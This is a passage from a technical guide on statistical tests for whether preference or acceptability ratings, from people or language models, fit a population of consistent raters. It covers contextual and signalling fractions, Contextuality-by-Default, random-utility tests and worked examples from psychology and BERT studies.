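To see that no population fits the table, write +1 for an accepted answer and −1 for a rejected one. The product of two marks is then 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Its average over raters, the correlation, is the match rate minus the mismatch rate. This is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 in the first three contexts and −0.7 in the fourth. Subtracting the fourth correlation from the sum of the others gives

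0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 − (−0.7) = 2.8.

For a rater with fixed marks, the same quantity is

a1·b1 + a1·b2 + a2·b1 − a2·b2 = a1·(b1 + b2) + a2·(b1 − b2).

If b1 and b2 have the same mark, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they have different marks, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore 2 or −2 for all 16 types. An average over any mixture of them can't exceed 2, so no population of fixed raters can produce 2.8.

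More generally, if the match rate is m in the first three contexts and 1 − m in the fourth, the sum is 4(2m − 1), which stays within the limit only if m is at most 0.75. The rule from the first section gives the same threshold. The marks cannot match in all of the first three contexts and also differ in the fourth, so the probabilities of these four statements can add up to at most 3, but in the table they add up to 3.4.

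The minus sign can go on any of the four contexts, and the sum also has a lower limit of −2, so there are eight inequalities. *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* (2017) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for the four variables to have a joint distribution. Therefore, if the data have marginal agreement and satisfy all eight inequalities, some population of raters could have produced them.

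### How much of the data a population can explain

Other designs have different inequalities, and listing them all is often impractical. A linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, makes the list unnecessary.

The program uses an incidence matrix M with a row for each possible combination of marks in each context and a column for each type of rater, which gives 16 rows and 16 columns here. An entry is 1 if that type would give those marks in that context, and 0 otherwise. For example, the column for a rater who accepts every answer except b2 has a 1 in four rows: both accepted for a1 and b1, only a1 accepted for a1 and b2, both accepted for a2 and b1, and only a2 accepted for a2 and b2.

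Let v be the list of observed shares, in the same order as the rows. A population exists exactly when there are weights d, one for each type, with

M d = v and d ≥ 0.

The test must require that no weight is negative. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that without this requirement, the equations have a solution for all data with marginal agreement. In the example, one solution gives a weight of 15 percent to each of eight types and minus 2.5 percent to each of the other eight. This reproduces the table exactly, so an ordinary equation solver would find a perfect fit, even though no population can contain a negative share of raters.

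Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, relax the equations to find out how much of the data a population can explain. Their program looks for weights b that

maximize the sum of b, subject to M b ≤ v and b ≥ 0.

The weights can leave some of the judgments unexplained, but the total weight on any combination of judgments cannot exceed how often raters gave it. The largest possible sum of the weights is the non-contextual fraction, and the contextual fraction is 1 minus that sum.

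In the example, the best solution uses only raters who break exactly one of the four statements.

| Type of rater | Statement it breaks |
|---|---|
| Gives all four answers the same mark | a2 and b2 differ |
| Gives a2 a different mark from the rest | a2 and b1 match |
| Gives b2 a different mark from the rest | a1 and b2 match |
| Gives a1 and b2 one mark, a2 and b1 the other | a1 and b1 match |

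Each row covers two types, because swapping acceptance and rejection gives another rater who breaks the same statement. Each of the eight types has a weight of 7.5 percent, for a total of 60 percent. For a1 and b1, six types give matching marks and two give different ones, so these eight types account for 45 of the 85 percentage points of matches and all 15 points of mismatches. The remaining 40 points are all matches. The same is true in the next two contexts, but in the fourth the remaining 40 points are all mismatches. No type of rater fits this remainder, and the contextual fraction is 0.4.

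The 40 percent figure means that raters with fixed standards could have supplied at most 60 percent of the judgments. It does not show that 40 percent of the raters are inconsistent. Each rater marked only one pair, so nobody contradicted themselves, and a slight change of standards in everyone could produce the same table as a large change in a few people.

Abramsky and colleagues also prove several properties of the fraction that affect how an analyst should prepare the data.

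Merging scores into fewer categories can lower the contextual fraction but never raise it. The scores from 1 to 3 in the earlier table of nine judgments had a contextual fraction of 1. If an analyst counts only a score of 3 as acceptable, each answer is acceptable to a third of raters, and no rater accepts both answers in a batch. A population in which a third of raters accept only A, a third only B and a third only C reproduces this exactly, so the fraction drops to 0. Analysts should therefore run the test on the original scale if there are enough ratings.

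Pooling groups of raters can also hide a conflict, because the fraction for a mixture is at most the weighted average of the groups' fractions. Suppose a second group of equal size has match rates of 15 percent in the first three contexts and 85 percent in the fourth. Its fraction is also 0.4, but pooling the two groups gives a match rate of 50 percent in every context and a fraction of 0.

If the analyst puts datasets about separate items into one program, the result is the largest of their fractions. For example, one prompt with a fraction of 0.4 among 999 consistent ones would give the whole collection a fraction of 0.4. It is therefore better to compute the fraction for each prompt and report how the results vary.

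### Finding the inequality that fails

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for a charge y on each row of the matrix that will

minimize the sum of y × v, subject to Mᵀ y ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.

The constraint requires the charges for each type of rater to total at least 1 across all contexts. If a population of raters produced the data, the total charge for the data must therefore also be at least 1. The program finds the charges that minimize the data's total.

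In the example, the best choice is to charge 1 for every combination of marks that breaks one of the four statements and nothing for the rest. Every type of rater breaks at least one statement and so is charged at least 1. Raters in the table break each statement 15 percent of the time, so the total charge for the data is only 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. This also proves that the 60 percent found above is the maximum. The charge for any larger group of fixed raters would exceed 0.6, which is impossible because the group's judgments are part of the data.

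The charges define the inequality that the data violate most, relative to the largest violation possible. For the correlation sum, the limit is 2 and the largest value that any table could reach is 4, so the relative violation is

(2.8 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.4.

Abramsky and colleagues prove that the largest relative violation equals the contextual fraction, so an analyst gets one number for the size of the conflict and an inequality that shows which judgments are involved.

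In a larger dataset, many contexts may have no charges, so the inequality doesn't include them. For example, if raters had also marked a1 beside a fifth answer that appears nowhere else, that context would add nothing to the conflict. Looking only at contexts with charges can narrow a search from hundreds of batches to a few. But there may be several optimal sets of charges, so a context without charges in one solution may still have problems.

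The inequality does not show which of the four contexts is responsible for the misfit. The pair a2 and b2 looks suspicious because its marks usually differ. Raising its match rate from 15 to 55 percent would make the data fit a population, but so would lowering the rate for a1 and b1 from 85 to 45 percent. Which pair looks odd also depends on the labels. If the analyst swapped "acceptable" and "not acceptable" for a2 alone, the pair with mostly different marks would be a2 and b1.

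More ratings can locate the inconsistency, much as extra comparisons did for the loop of four answers in HodgeRank. Suppose new raters mark b1 and b2 together. Each of these answers matches a1 in 85 percent of judgments, so in a consistent population they must match each other at least 70 percent of the time. But b1 usually matches a2 and b2 usually differs from it, so they can match each other at most 30 percent of the time. If the new match rate is 72 percent, it fits the ratings that involve a1 but not those that involve a2. If it is 50 percent, it fits neither group.

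*ConteXtuAlity* (Vallée, 2026) provides a Python package that builds the incidence matrix from lists of measurements, contexts and outcomes, then computes the contextual fraction. In one of its examples, a physics experiment with the same design as the four answers, the correlation sum was about 2.526 and the contextual fraction was 0.263.

In another example, the fraction depended heavily on what counted as the same item. An experiment had five measurements in a loop, each in two contexts, and gave a fraction of 0.447. But the experimenters had performed one of the measurements differently in its two contexts. When Vallée entered it as two separate measurements, the loop opened and the fraction fell to 0.065. A design without a loop can't be contextual if the marginals agree, so the remaining 0.065 comes from small differences between them. The same problem applies to ratings, because the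 limit of 2 assumes that a1 has a single mark beside both b1 and b2. *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* points out that the inequality no longer follows once the variables are labeled by context.

### Three strengths of conflict

The four-answer example is contextual only in the weakest, probabilistic sense. Every combination of marks occurs in every context, so each type of rater could exist, but no population of these raters would produce the observed proportions.

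A possibilistic conflict already appears when the analyst records only whether each combination ever occurs. Abramsky and Brandenburger take their example from the physicist Lucien Hardy. In terms of ratings, it has four facts:

- Some raters reject both a1 and b1.
- No rater rejects both a2 and b1.
- No rater rejects both a1 and b2.
- No rater accepts both a2 and b2.

If a rater with fixed marks rejected a1 and b1, the second fact means that they would accept a2, and the third means that they would accept b2. The fourth fact rules out accepting both, so no rater with fixed marks could have given those two rejections, however rare they are. Other judgments in the same data are unproblematic, because a rater who accepts a1 and b1 and rejects a2 and b2 is compatible with all four facts.

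*Contextuality and the Weak Axiom in the Theory of Choice* likewise reduces probabilistic choices to which options people ever choose. With real ratings, a single careless click can turn "never" into "once" and remove the contradiction. A version of the argument that allows for exceptions is safer. Every fixed rater who rejects a1 and b1 must also violate at least one of the last three facts, so the share of joint rejections can't exceed the sum of the three shares that should be zero. If slips raise each of those to 1 percent, a population can explain joint rejections by at most 3 percent of raters. The four-answer table fails the same check once the analyst swaps "acceptable" and "not acceptable" for both a2 and b2. Raters reject a1 and b1 together in 42.5 percent of judgments, but the other three shares are then 7.5 percent each, so the limit is 22.5 percent.

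In a strong conflict, no type of rater is compatible with the data. The standard example is the Popescu-Rohrlich box, an imaginary device that physicists use to study correlations stronger than quantum mechanics allows. In its ratings version, the marks always match in the first three contexts and always differ in the fourth. A rater who accepts a1 must accept b1 and b2, but accepting b1 requires accepting a2 and accepting b2 requires rejecting it. Rejecting a1 leads to a similar contradiction.

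Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that a conflict is strong exactly when the contextual fraction is 1. The 40 percent left over in the example is a strong conflict. Abramsky and colleagues show that this is always true of what remains after as much of the ratings as possible has been attributed to a population of raters. For two answers from each of two models and two possible marks, Ray Lal proved that the box and its relabelled versions are the only strong patterns. Larger designs have other strong patterns, such as the table of nine judgments.

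Every strong conflict is also possibilistic, and every possibilistic conflict is also probabilistic, but neither implication holds in reverse. In a large dataset, almost every combination of marks is likely to occur at least once, so tests for strong and possibilistic conflicts will nearly always find none, and the contextual fraction is more informative.

### Allowing only rankings

The program needs a change when raters choose between answers instead of marking each one. As the section on encoding showed, every set of pairwise choices passes if the analyst treats each pair as a separate measurement. This happens because some columns of the matrix represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

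The remedy is to delete those columns. For three answers, the matrix has six rows, one for each possible winner of each pair, and six of its eight columns remain.

For the 3/4 triangle from the first section, the best solution with the remaining columns gives a weight of 0.25 to each of A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. These rankings use up all the votes against the cycle, leaving an unexplained share of 0.25 that is purely cyclic.

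Economists call the restricted version a test of random utility. A random-utility model assumes that each person has a ranking of the options, drawn from a fixed distribution, and picks the highest-ranked option available. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) tests whether a population of rational consumers could have produced observed spending patterns. Its equation has the same form as the one for raters, with a column for each rational type of consumer and nonnegative weights. In British household data, the estimated patterns did not fit the model exactly, but the misfit was not statistically significant.

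For pairwise choices, the set of all data that pass is the linear ordering polytope. A polytope is a shape with flat sides and corners in any number of dimensions. This one has a dimension for each pair of answers, which records the share of raters who prefer the first answer to the second. Each ranking is a corner, where every share is 0 or 1, and mixtures of rankings fill the space between the corners. With three answers, the shape is a cube with the two corners that represent cycles cut off.

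Each flat side corresponds to an inequality that the shares must satisfy. For up to five answers, the only ones needed are the triangle inequalities from the first section and the requirement that shares lie between 0 and 1. For more than five, *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) considers a manageable complete list of inequalities out of reach, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports similar doubts. The dual program is especially useful here because it finds an inequality that the data violate without needing the full list. However, the number of rankings grows very quickly with the number of answers, a problem discussed in the section on computation.

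The test also applies to choices from larger menus. If raters have chosen from every possible menu, a complete list of conditions is known, the Block–Marschak inequalities. For three answers, their meaning is simple. The share who choose A from {A, B}, minus the share who choose A from {A, B, C}, is the share of raters who rank C first, A second and B third. A share can't be negative, so adding C to the menu can never make A more popular. Another condition is

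1 − P(A from {A, B}) − P(A from {A, C}) + P(A from {A, B, C}) ≥ 0,

where the left side is the share of raters who rank A last. The rater in an earlier section who switched from a to b when c became available violates the first kind of condition if the switch is common enough to make b more popular.

Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, tested two language models this way, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They asked each model to buy one Apple Watch from each of 8,807 menus drawn from 18 watches, including every pair and every set of three. Each model chose 2,000 times from each menu, with the watches in random order. The distance from the observed choices to the nearest data that a population could produce was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The test rejected random utility for both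 models, with p-values of 0.000.

A single reward with random error can't explain those choices either, as long as the error doesn't depend on the menu, because such a reward is a special case of random utility. A mixture of personas with different tastes in watches can't explain them either. The model's ranking of the watches, or the way it chooses, must vary with the menu. The two models' distances are comparable only because both models saw the same menus, since more menus give more opportunities for misfit. The distances also measure only shopping choices, and a model that chooses watches inconsistently may still judge answers consistently.

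The analyst can allow other kinds of rater by keeping other columns. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) surveys five kinds of order, each with its own polytope. If raters may declare ties among three answers, the analyst would keep the 13 rankings counted earlier. A rater might also notice no difference between A and B or between B and C and still prefer A to C, because two small differences add up to a noticeable one. Allowing such raters adds six columns. Each addition makes the test easier to pass, so the analyst should choose the columns before seeing the result.

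### A population without a single reward

Passing the test shows that some population of rewards could have produced the data, but not that a single reward could have. The 2/3 triangle, for example, passes even though no single reward could have produced it.

The same can happen with acceptability marks. Suppose raters still accept each of the four answers half the time, but the match rates are 70 percent in the first three contexts and 30 percent in the fourth. The correlation sum is 1.6, which is within the limit, so some population of raters could have produced these marks and the contextual fraction is 0.

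Suppose instead that every rater applies one shared reward with independent random errors and accepts an answer when the reward plus the error is high enough. The four acceptance rates are equal, so a reward model trained on them would give all four answers the same score. Independent errors would then make the marks match half the time in every context, which contradicts all four match rates. Letting some raters be stricter than others doesn't explain the ratings either, because strictness affects both answers in the same direction. It can only raise the match rates above 50 percent, and the rate for a2 and b2 is 30 percent.

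In a population that does fit the ratings, some raters accept a2 and reject b2, and others do the reverse. If a developer trained on a single score because the ratings passed this test, the model would be indifferent between the two answers, even though most raters clearly prefer one or the other.

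## Handling ratings that shift with context

The population test in the previous section assumes marginal agreement, meaning that raters accept an answer equally often whatever they see beside it. Human raters rarely satisfy this assumption. A mediocre answer looks better next to a bad one than next to a good one. The answer a rater reads first can set the standard for the second, and asking about errors draws attention to different things than asking about helpfulness. Any of these contrast, order and framing effects can make an answer's acceptance rate vary between contexts, which is called signalling.

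The shifts can be very large. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, cite an experiment by Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo in which people chose one of two animals and one of two sounds to go with it. People chose the tiger over the cat 86 percent of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but 23 percent of the time when they were snorts and meows. Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, state that behavioural experiments never satisfy marginal agreement.

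### Why shifts need their own measurement

A joint distribution over all the answers gives each answer only one acceptance rate. If raters accept a1 50 percent of the time beside b1 and 56.25 percent beside b2, no joint distribution can match both figures. Amaral and Duarte (2019) state in *Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality* that data with a joint distribution always have marginal agreement. Any shift in an answer's acceptance rate, however small, therefore rules out a population of raters with fixed marks.

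A shift in an answer's ratings between contexts also makes the contextual fraction positive, even in a design without loops. Fixed raters can account for at most the 50 percent who accept a1 in both contexts and the 43.75 percent who reject it in both, so at least 6.25 percent of the data remain unexplained. A positive contextual fraction can therefore come from a shift or from contextuality, and an analyst should measure the two separately. A shift changes how good one answer looks on average, so comparing that answer's rates across contexts is enough to find it. Contextuality appears only in how raters combine their marks across several contexts.

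The table shows how the two interact. It uses the four answers from the previous section and assumes that raters become a little more generous in two of the contexts. The entries are percentages of raters.

| Context | Both accepted | Only the a answer | Only the b answer | Neither | Acceptance rate of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 50 |
| a1 and b2 | 48.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 36.25 | 56.25 |
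| a2 and b1 | 48.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 36.25 | 56.25 |
| a2 and b2 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |

The marks still match in 85 percent of judgments in each of the first three contexts and in 15 percent in the last, so the correlation sum remains 2.8. But the limit of 2 depends on the marks being fixed, so it no longer applies without adjustment.

### Contextuality-by-Default

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed Contextuality-by-Default, which treats the same question in two contexts as two different variables. "a1 beside b1" and "a1 beside b2" become separate variables, so the example has eight variables instead of four. Relabelling alone would make the test useless, as the section on encoding explained, so the method also requires the two copies of each answer to agree as often as their acceptance rates allow.

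No rater saw a1 in both contexts, so the analyst has to imagine how the same rater would have marked it in each. With acceptance rates of 50 and 56.25 percent, at most 50 percent of raters could accept a1 in both contexts and at most 43.75 percent could reject it in both. The two marks can therefore match for at most 93.75 percent of raters. An imagined joint distribution that reaches this maximum is called a maximal coupling. If the maximal couplings for all four answers are compatible with the four observed tables, the shifts in acceptance rates are enough to explain the data. If not, the data are contextual in the extended sense.

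In the example, there are eight statements that can't all be true together. Three are that the marks match in the first three contexts, and one is that they differ in the fourth. The other four are that each answer gets the same mark in both of its contexts. By the rule from the first section, the probabilities of eight such statements can add up to at most 7. Here they add up to

4 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.9375 = 7.15,

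so the data are contextual. If each acceptance rate shifted by 12.5 points instead, the copies could agree for only 87.5 percent of raters. The total would then be 6.9, which is within the limit.

The same result follows from the contextual fraction, which is still 0.4 because the mixture of raters from the previous section also fits inside this table. At least 40 percent of raters must therefore change some mark between contexts. If 6.25 percent change their mark on each of the four answers, at most 25 percent change any mark, which is too few. With shifts of 12.5 points, up to 50 percent could, which is enough.

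Kujala and Dzhafarov proved a general criterion for cyclic designs, in which the contexts are pairs arranged in a ring and each answer belongs to exactly two of them. With marks again written as +1 and −1, and n standing for the number of contexts, the data are contextual exactly when

D = S − (n − 2) − Δ > 0.

S is the largest sum the correlations can have after an odd number of them have their signs reversed. Δ is the sum of the differences between each answer's average marks in its two contexts. The two possible marks are 2 apart, so a change in an answer's acceptance rate changes its average mark by twice as much. A shift of 6.25 percentage points in the acceptance rate therefore adds 0.125 to Δ.

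| Shift in each of the four acceptance rates | S | Δ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6.25 points | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 points | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 12.5 points | 2.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Amaral and Duarte show that this criterion is the ordinary contextuality test applied to a ring twice as long, in which observed contexts alternate with imagined ones. An analyst can therefore add the maximal couplings to the data as extra contexts and use existing software.

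The smallest cyclic design has two contexts and is useful for studying order effects. Suppose raters accept or reject each of two answers, A and B, with A shown first to some raters and B shown first to others. The match rate is the share of raters who give both answers the same mark. The data are contextual if the match rate differs between the two orders by more than the total shift in the two acceptance rates. If A's acceptance rate shifts by 25 points and B's doesn't change, the data are contextual only if the match rate changes by more than 25 points.

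Real data with order effects seem to pass this test easily. Wang and Busemeyer collected many pairs of survey questions asked in both orders and found that people gave matching answers to a pair almost equally often in either order. Basieva and colleagues report that none of these pairs is contextual. The order changed how often people agreed with each question, and that change explains everything the test can detect. Strong order effects in a set of ratings are therefore little reason to expect contextuality.

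### The signalling fraction

*Corrected Bell and Noncontextuality Inequalities for Realistic Experiments* (Vallée, Emeriau and colleagues, 2023) offers a second way to handle shifts. It uses the signalling fraction, which is the smallest share of the data that an analyst must set aside for the rest to have marginal agreement. A linear program finds this fraction in almost the same way as the contextual fraction, except that a type of rater may have a negative weight as long as no combination of marks has a negative total. The remaining data may therefore be contextual.

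The signalling fraction for the shifted table is 0.0625. Removing 6.25 points of joint acceptances from the two generous contexts, and 6.25 points of joint rejections from the other two, leaves every answer accepted by 50 percent and rejected by 43.75 percent. Vallée and colleagues prove that the fraction is never smaller than the largest shift in any one rate. It can be much larger. In one of their examples it is 1, although no rate shifts by more than about 28 points.

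The analyst then has to decide how much contextuality the signalling could explain, which requires an assumption about the raters. The simplest is that each rater either has fixed marks or lets the neighbouring answer change them. If at most a share σ of raters are swayed, the contextual fraction can't exceed σ. In the shifted table, at least 40 percent must be swayed, but only 6.25 percent can be detected from the acceptance rates. An analyst who assumes that all swayed raters can be detected this way would conclude that the table is contextual.

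The main theorem of Vallée and colleagues also covers raters who mark partly at random. Suppose up to a share η of each type's behaviour is random and up to a share σ depends on the context. This randomness may be coordinated between the two answers on the screen, unlike the independent errors in the previous section, which could never produce contextuality. If σ + 2η is less than 1, the contextual fraction is at most η. For four answers, the limit on the correlation sum rises from 2 to 2 + 2η.

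Physicists can estimate η by repeating a measurement. In an experiment with trapped ions, repeated measurements gave the same result at least 97 percent of the time. Vallée and colleagues infer an η of about 0.06 for a pair of measurements, which raises the limit to 2.12. The experiment's value was 2.526, well above the limit. If raters gave the same mark 90 percent of the time when asked again, the same calculation would give an η of 0.19 and a limit of 2.38, which the sum of 2.8 still exceeds. But the calculation assumes that the first measurement doesn't affect the second, and raters may remember their earlier answers.

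Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, use a much stricter rule, which they also credit to Vallée's group. They call data contextual only if

contextual fraction > 2 × number of contexts × signalling fraction.

For the shifted table, the right side is 2 × 4 × 0.0625 = 0.5. The contextual fraction is only 0.4, so the table fails this test, although it passes under Contextuality-by-Default. The shifts would have to be smaller than 5 points for the table to pass both. Reporting only that ratings are "contextual after correction for signalling" is therefore ambiguous.

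### Counting one measurement as two

In the five-measurement physics experiment from the previous section, counting one measurement as two cut the contextual fraction from 0.447 to 0.065. Vallée found a signalling fraction of 0.065 in both analyses. This is much smaller than the first contextual fraction but equal to the second, so in the second analysis signalling accounts for everything that a joint distribution can't explain.

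The shifts gave little reason to split the measurement, because its two versions produced the same result at almost identical rates, 47.1 and 46.9 percent. The case for splitting it was based entirely on how the experimenters had carried out the measurement.

Corrections for signalling are less drastic than a split because they let the two versions differ only by a limited amount. Vallée and colleagues compare three corrections, each of which gives the largest contextual fraction that can be explained without contextuality. This limit is 0.041 with the experimenters' correction, 0.072 with Vallée and colleagues' own, and 0.234 with a Contextuality-by-Default analysis. The observed fraction of 0.447 exceeds all three, but it wouldn't pass the rule in the language-model study, where the threshold would be 2 × 5 × 0.065 = 0.65.

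With ratings, the analyst likewise has to decide whether to treat an answer shown under two guidelines as one item or two. Comparing the acceptance rates under the two guidelines doesn't settle this, whether they are similar or different, so the analyst needs a reason like those in the section on encoding.

### The Snow Queen and Alice's dinner

Before 2017, psychologists had tried repeatedly to find contextuality in human judgments. Whenever Dzhafarov and colleagues reanalysed the data with Contextuality-by-Default, shifts in individual judgments between contexts explained all the apparent contextuality. Cervantes and Dzhafarov suspected that the correlations in those experiments had been too weak, so they designed an experiment to make them as strong as possible.

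The researchers recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and told them about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Snow Queen*. Gerda is beautiful and kind, the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil, the Old Finn Woman is unattractive and kind, and the Troll is unattractive and evil. Each person had to choose one of two characters and one of two characteristics to fit the story, in one of four versions of the task assigned at random. Of the 1,799 people who finished, just over 8 percent gave an answer that contradicted the story.

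Among the correct answers, the marks always match in three contexts and always differ in the fourth. S therefore has its maximum value of 4, and the test result depends only on the shifts.

| Choice | First context | Second context | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda over the Troll | 88.7% beside the choice about beauty | 84.1% beside the choice about kindness | 4.6 |
| Snow Queen over the Old Finn Woman | 83.7% beside the choice about beauty | 62.6% beside the choice about kindness | 21.1 |
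| Beautiful over unattractive | 88.7% with Gerda and the Troll | 83.7% with the Snow Queen and the Old Finn Woman | 5.0 |
| Kind over evil | 84.1% with Gerda and the Troll | 37.4% with the Snow Queen and the Old Finn Woman | 46.7 |

The shifts total 77.4 points, so Δ is 1.548 and D is 4 − 2 − 1.548 = 0.452. The 99.99 percent confidence interval runs from 0.226 to 0.668. Including the incorrect answers lowers D to 0.279, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.506. Both intervals are wide, but they lie entirely above zero.

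For the follow-up, Basieva and colleagues recruited 6,192 people online to advise a fictional character, Alice. In the first task, Alice wants to order two courses, one high in calories and one low. Some people chose a starter and a main course, some a main course and a dessert, and some a starter and a dessert. Everyone did all six tasks but saw only one context in each, and the software rejected choices that broke Alice's rule.

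| Task | Number of contexts | D |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | 3 | 1.361 |
| Clothes | 3 | 1.440 |
| Presents | 3 | 1.548 |
| Exercises | 3 | 1.223 |
| Directions on a walk | 4 | 0.758 |
| Coloured figures | 4 | −0.984 |

The 99.99 percent confidence intervals exclude zero for all six tasks, so five are contextual and one is not. In the meals task, nearly all the signalling came from dessert. People chose cake over coffee 34.2 percent of the time when also choosing a main course, but 65.3 percent of the time when also choosing a starter. The rates for the other two courses changed by less than one percentage point.

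### Whether the tasks force the result

One could object that the contradiction in these experiments is built into their design. Alice's rule requires each pair of courses to differ in calories, but three courses can't all differ from one another when there are only two calorie levels.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply with a table in which everyone answers correctly but the proportions differ from the observed ones by 7 points. That table's D is −0.004, so the story doesn't guarantee contextuality. They also generated random tables with only correct answers, and about two-thirds were noncontextual. Basieva and colleagues point to the coloured figures, where the correlations were just as strong but the shifts were too large for contextuality.

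These replies show that either verdict was possible, but they don't show that a positive verdict means much. When everyone follows the instructions, S is always at its maximum, so the data are contextual whenever the shifts total less than 100 points. People who flipped a coin for one course and followed Alice's rule for the other would give a D of 2, the highest possible value. If everyone agreed on what to choose in each context, D would be 0 or −4. The first four tasks have the same form as the faulty encoding described earlier, which gives the winner of a comparison 1 and the loser 0, and their scores follow the same formula.

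We can learn about raters from such a test only if they can accept both answers or neither. Strong correlations would then come from the raters rather than from the format.

### Why the language-model counts differ so much

Lo and colleagues used BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Their template introduces two nouns, such as an apple and a strawberry, followed by three sentences with a missing noun. In the first, the missing noun is red and the same one is round. In the second, it is round and the same one is sweet. In the third, it is sweet and the *other* one is red. For each sentence, the researchers rescaled BERT's probabilities for the two nouns to add up to 1.

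Filling the template with nouns and adjectives that occur together in the Simple English Wikipedia gave 866,108 pairs of nouns and 51,966,480 instances. Of these instances, 77,118 (0.148 percent) were contextual under the strict rule based on the signalling fraction, which the paper calls the sheaf criterion. Under Contextuality-by-Default, 36,938,948 (71.1 percent) were contextual, including all 77,118 that met the sheaf criterion.

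The counts differ because the template's wording fixes the correlations, so only the shifts vary. The contextual fraction is always 1, so with three contexts the sheaf criterion requires a signalling fraction below 1/6. That happens only if BERT gives each noun a probability between about 41.7 and 58.3 percent in all three sentences. BERT usually gives one noun a probability well above that range.

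Under Contextuality-by-Default, the shifts only have to total less than 100 points for an instance to count as contextual. Suppose BERT puts 99 percent on "apple" in every sentence. "Round" and "sweet" refer to the apple 99 percent of the time in both their contexts. But "red" refers to the apple 99 percent of the time in the first sentence and 1 percent in the third, where it describes the other fruit. The shifts total 98 points, so the instance counts as contextual, with a D of 0.04. Its signalling fraction, the other measure, is 0.98, nearly the maximum.

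The instances are most concentrated exactly on the borderline for Contextuality-by-Default, where the signalling fraction is 1 and Δ is 2, because BERT often gives the same noun a probability near 1 in every sentence. A tiny change in these probabilities can then change whether an instance counts as contextual. The 71.1 percent figure would be more informative if the paper also gave the share of instances with D well above zero.

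Both counts rise when the two nouns are similar in meaning. Among the most similar 1 percent of pairs, 0.50 percent of instances passed the sheaf criterion and 81.83 percent passed Contextuality-by-Default. *A Model of Anaphoric Ambiguities using Sheaf Theoretic Quantum-like Contextuality and BERT* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2022), a much smaller earlier study by the same group, used 11 pairs of similar nouns and found rates of about 3 and 84 percent. Similar nouns tend to get more even probabilities, which makes the shifts smaller, so a high count mostly shows that BERT's probabilities didn't clearly favor either noun for the gap. BERT also never scored two adjectives together, since the researchers derived each joint table from a single probability and the wording of the sentence.

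### What the maximal coupling assumes

Lo and colleagues call the interpretation of a maximal coupling "less clear" than that of their own criterion. Using the coupling means assuming that as few raters as possible would have changed their marks. If 10 percent of raters became stricter about a1 when it appeared beside b2 and another 10 percent became more lenient, its acceptance rate would stay the same, and the coupling would count no rater as having changed. Vallée and colleagues call the corresponding assumption in their own framework strong, namely that hidden dependence on context is no larger than the visible signalling.

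Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply that "direct influence" in their theory is a mathematical term for a difference between distributions, not a psychological mechanism. They add that the only examples they know of in which influences cancel exactly are artificial.

That is a reasonable defence in physics, but it is weaker for ratings. In the original four-answer example, some unsure raters turned against a2 and others against b2 when they saw the two together, so the changes cancelled and the acceptance rates stayed at 50 percent. Real raters could plausibly behave this way, so a contextual result in ratings may come from ordinary influence between neighbouring answers that cancels out in the averages.

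When an answer appears in three or more contexts, there may be several maximal couplings. Amaral and Duarte note that noncontextual data can then become contextual when the analyst ignores some of the measurements. Dzhafarov and Kujala regard this as a defect and prefer a stricter coupling that is also maximal for every subset of an answer's contexts, but some data have no such coupling. Amaral and Duarte keep the original version, since a few badly run contexts could hide an effect that is visible in the rest. They think researchers still need to justify their choice of coupling. The problem doesn't arise for accept-or-reject marks when each answer appears in only two contexts, which is a good reason to design a test that way.

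None of these results shows that anyone has inconsistent values. A person could rank all of Alice's possible meals in one fixed order and still give contextual answers, because the rule makes the value of each course depend on the other. Basieva and colleagues describe a simple model in which each person has an intended choice for all three courses and picks an allowed combination at random if the intended one breaks the rule. This model can reproduce the results of the first four tasks exactly. They present contextuality as a property of the data that a psychological model has to match, not as an explanation of why people choose as they do.

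### What to report

An analyst should first report each answer's acceptance rate in every context, together with the signalling fraction. Next come the contextual fraction and, for a cyclic design, S, Δ and D. The report should name the correction it uses, and the analyst should choose that correction before seeing the result. For the shifted table, it might read:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest shift in an acceptance rate | 6.25 points |
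| Signalling fraction | 0.0625 |
| Contextual fraction | 0.4 |
| S, Δ and D | 2.8, 0.5 and 0.3 |
| Contextual by Contextuality-by-Default | Yes |
| Contextual by the rule in the language-model study | No |

If D is zero or negative, the shifts are enough to explain the ratings. The ratings are still inconsistent, because an answer's acceptance rate depends on its neighbours and no single set of fixed marks can explain that. A reward model trained on those ratings will learn an average over the neighbours each answer happened to have.

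## How much computation the tests need

The computation needed depends far more on which question we ask than on the number of judgments. The examples so far have only a handful of answers each, and any computer can test them instantly. With 20 answers, searching for a directed cycle is still instant, but the linear program for the contextual fraction can have trillions of unknowns.

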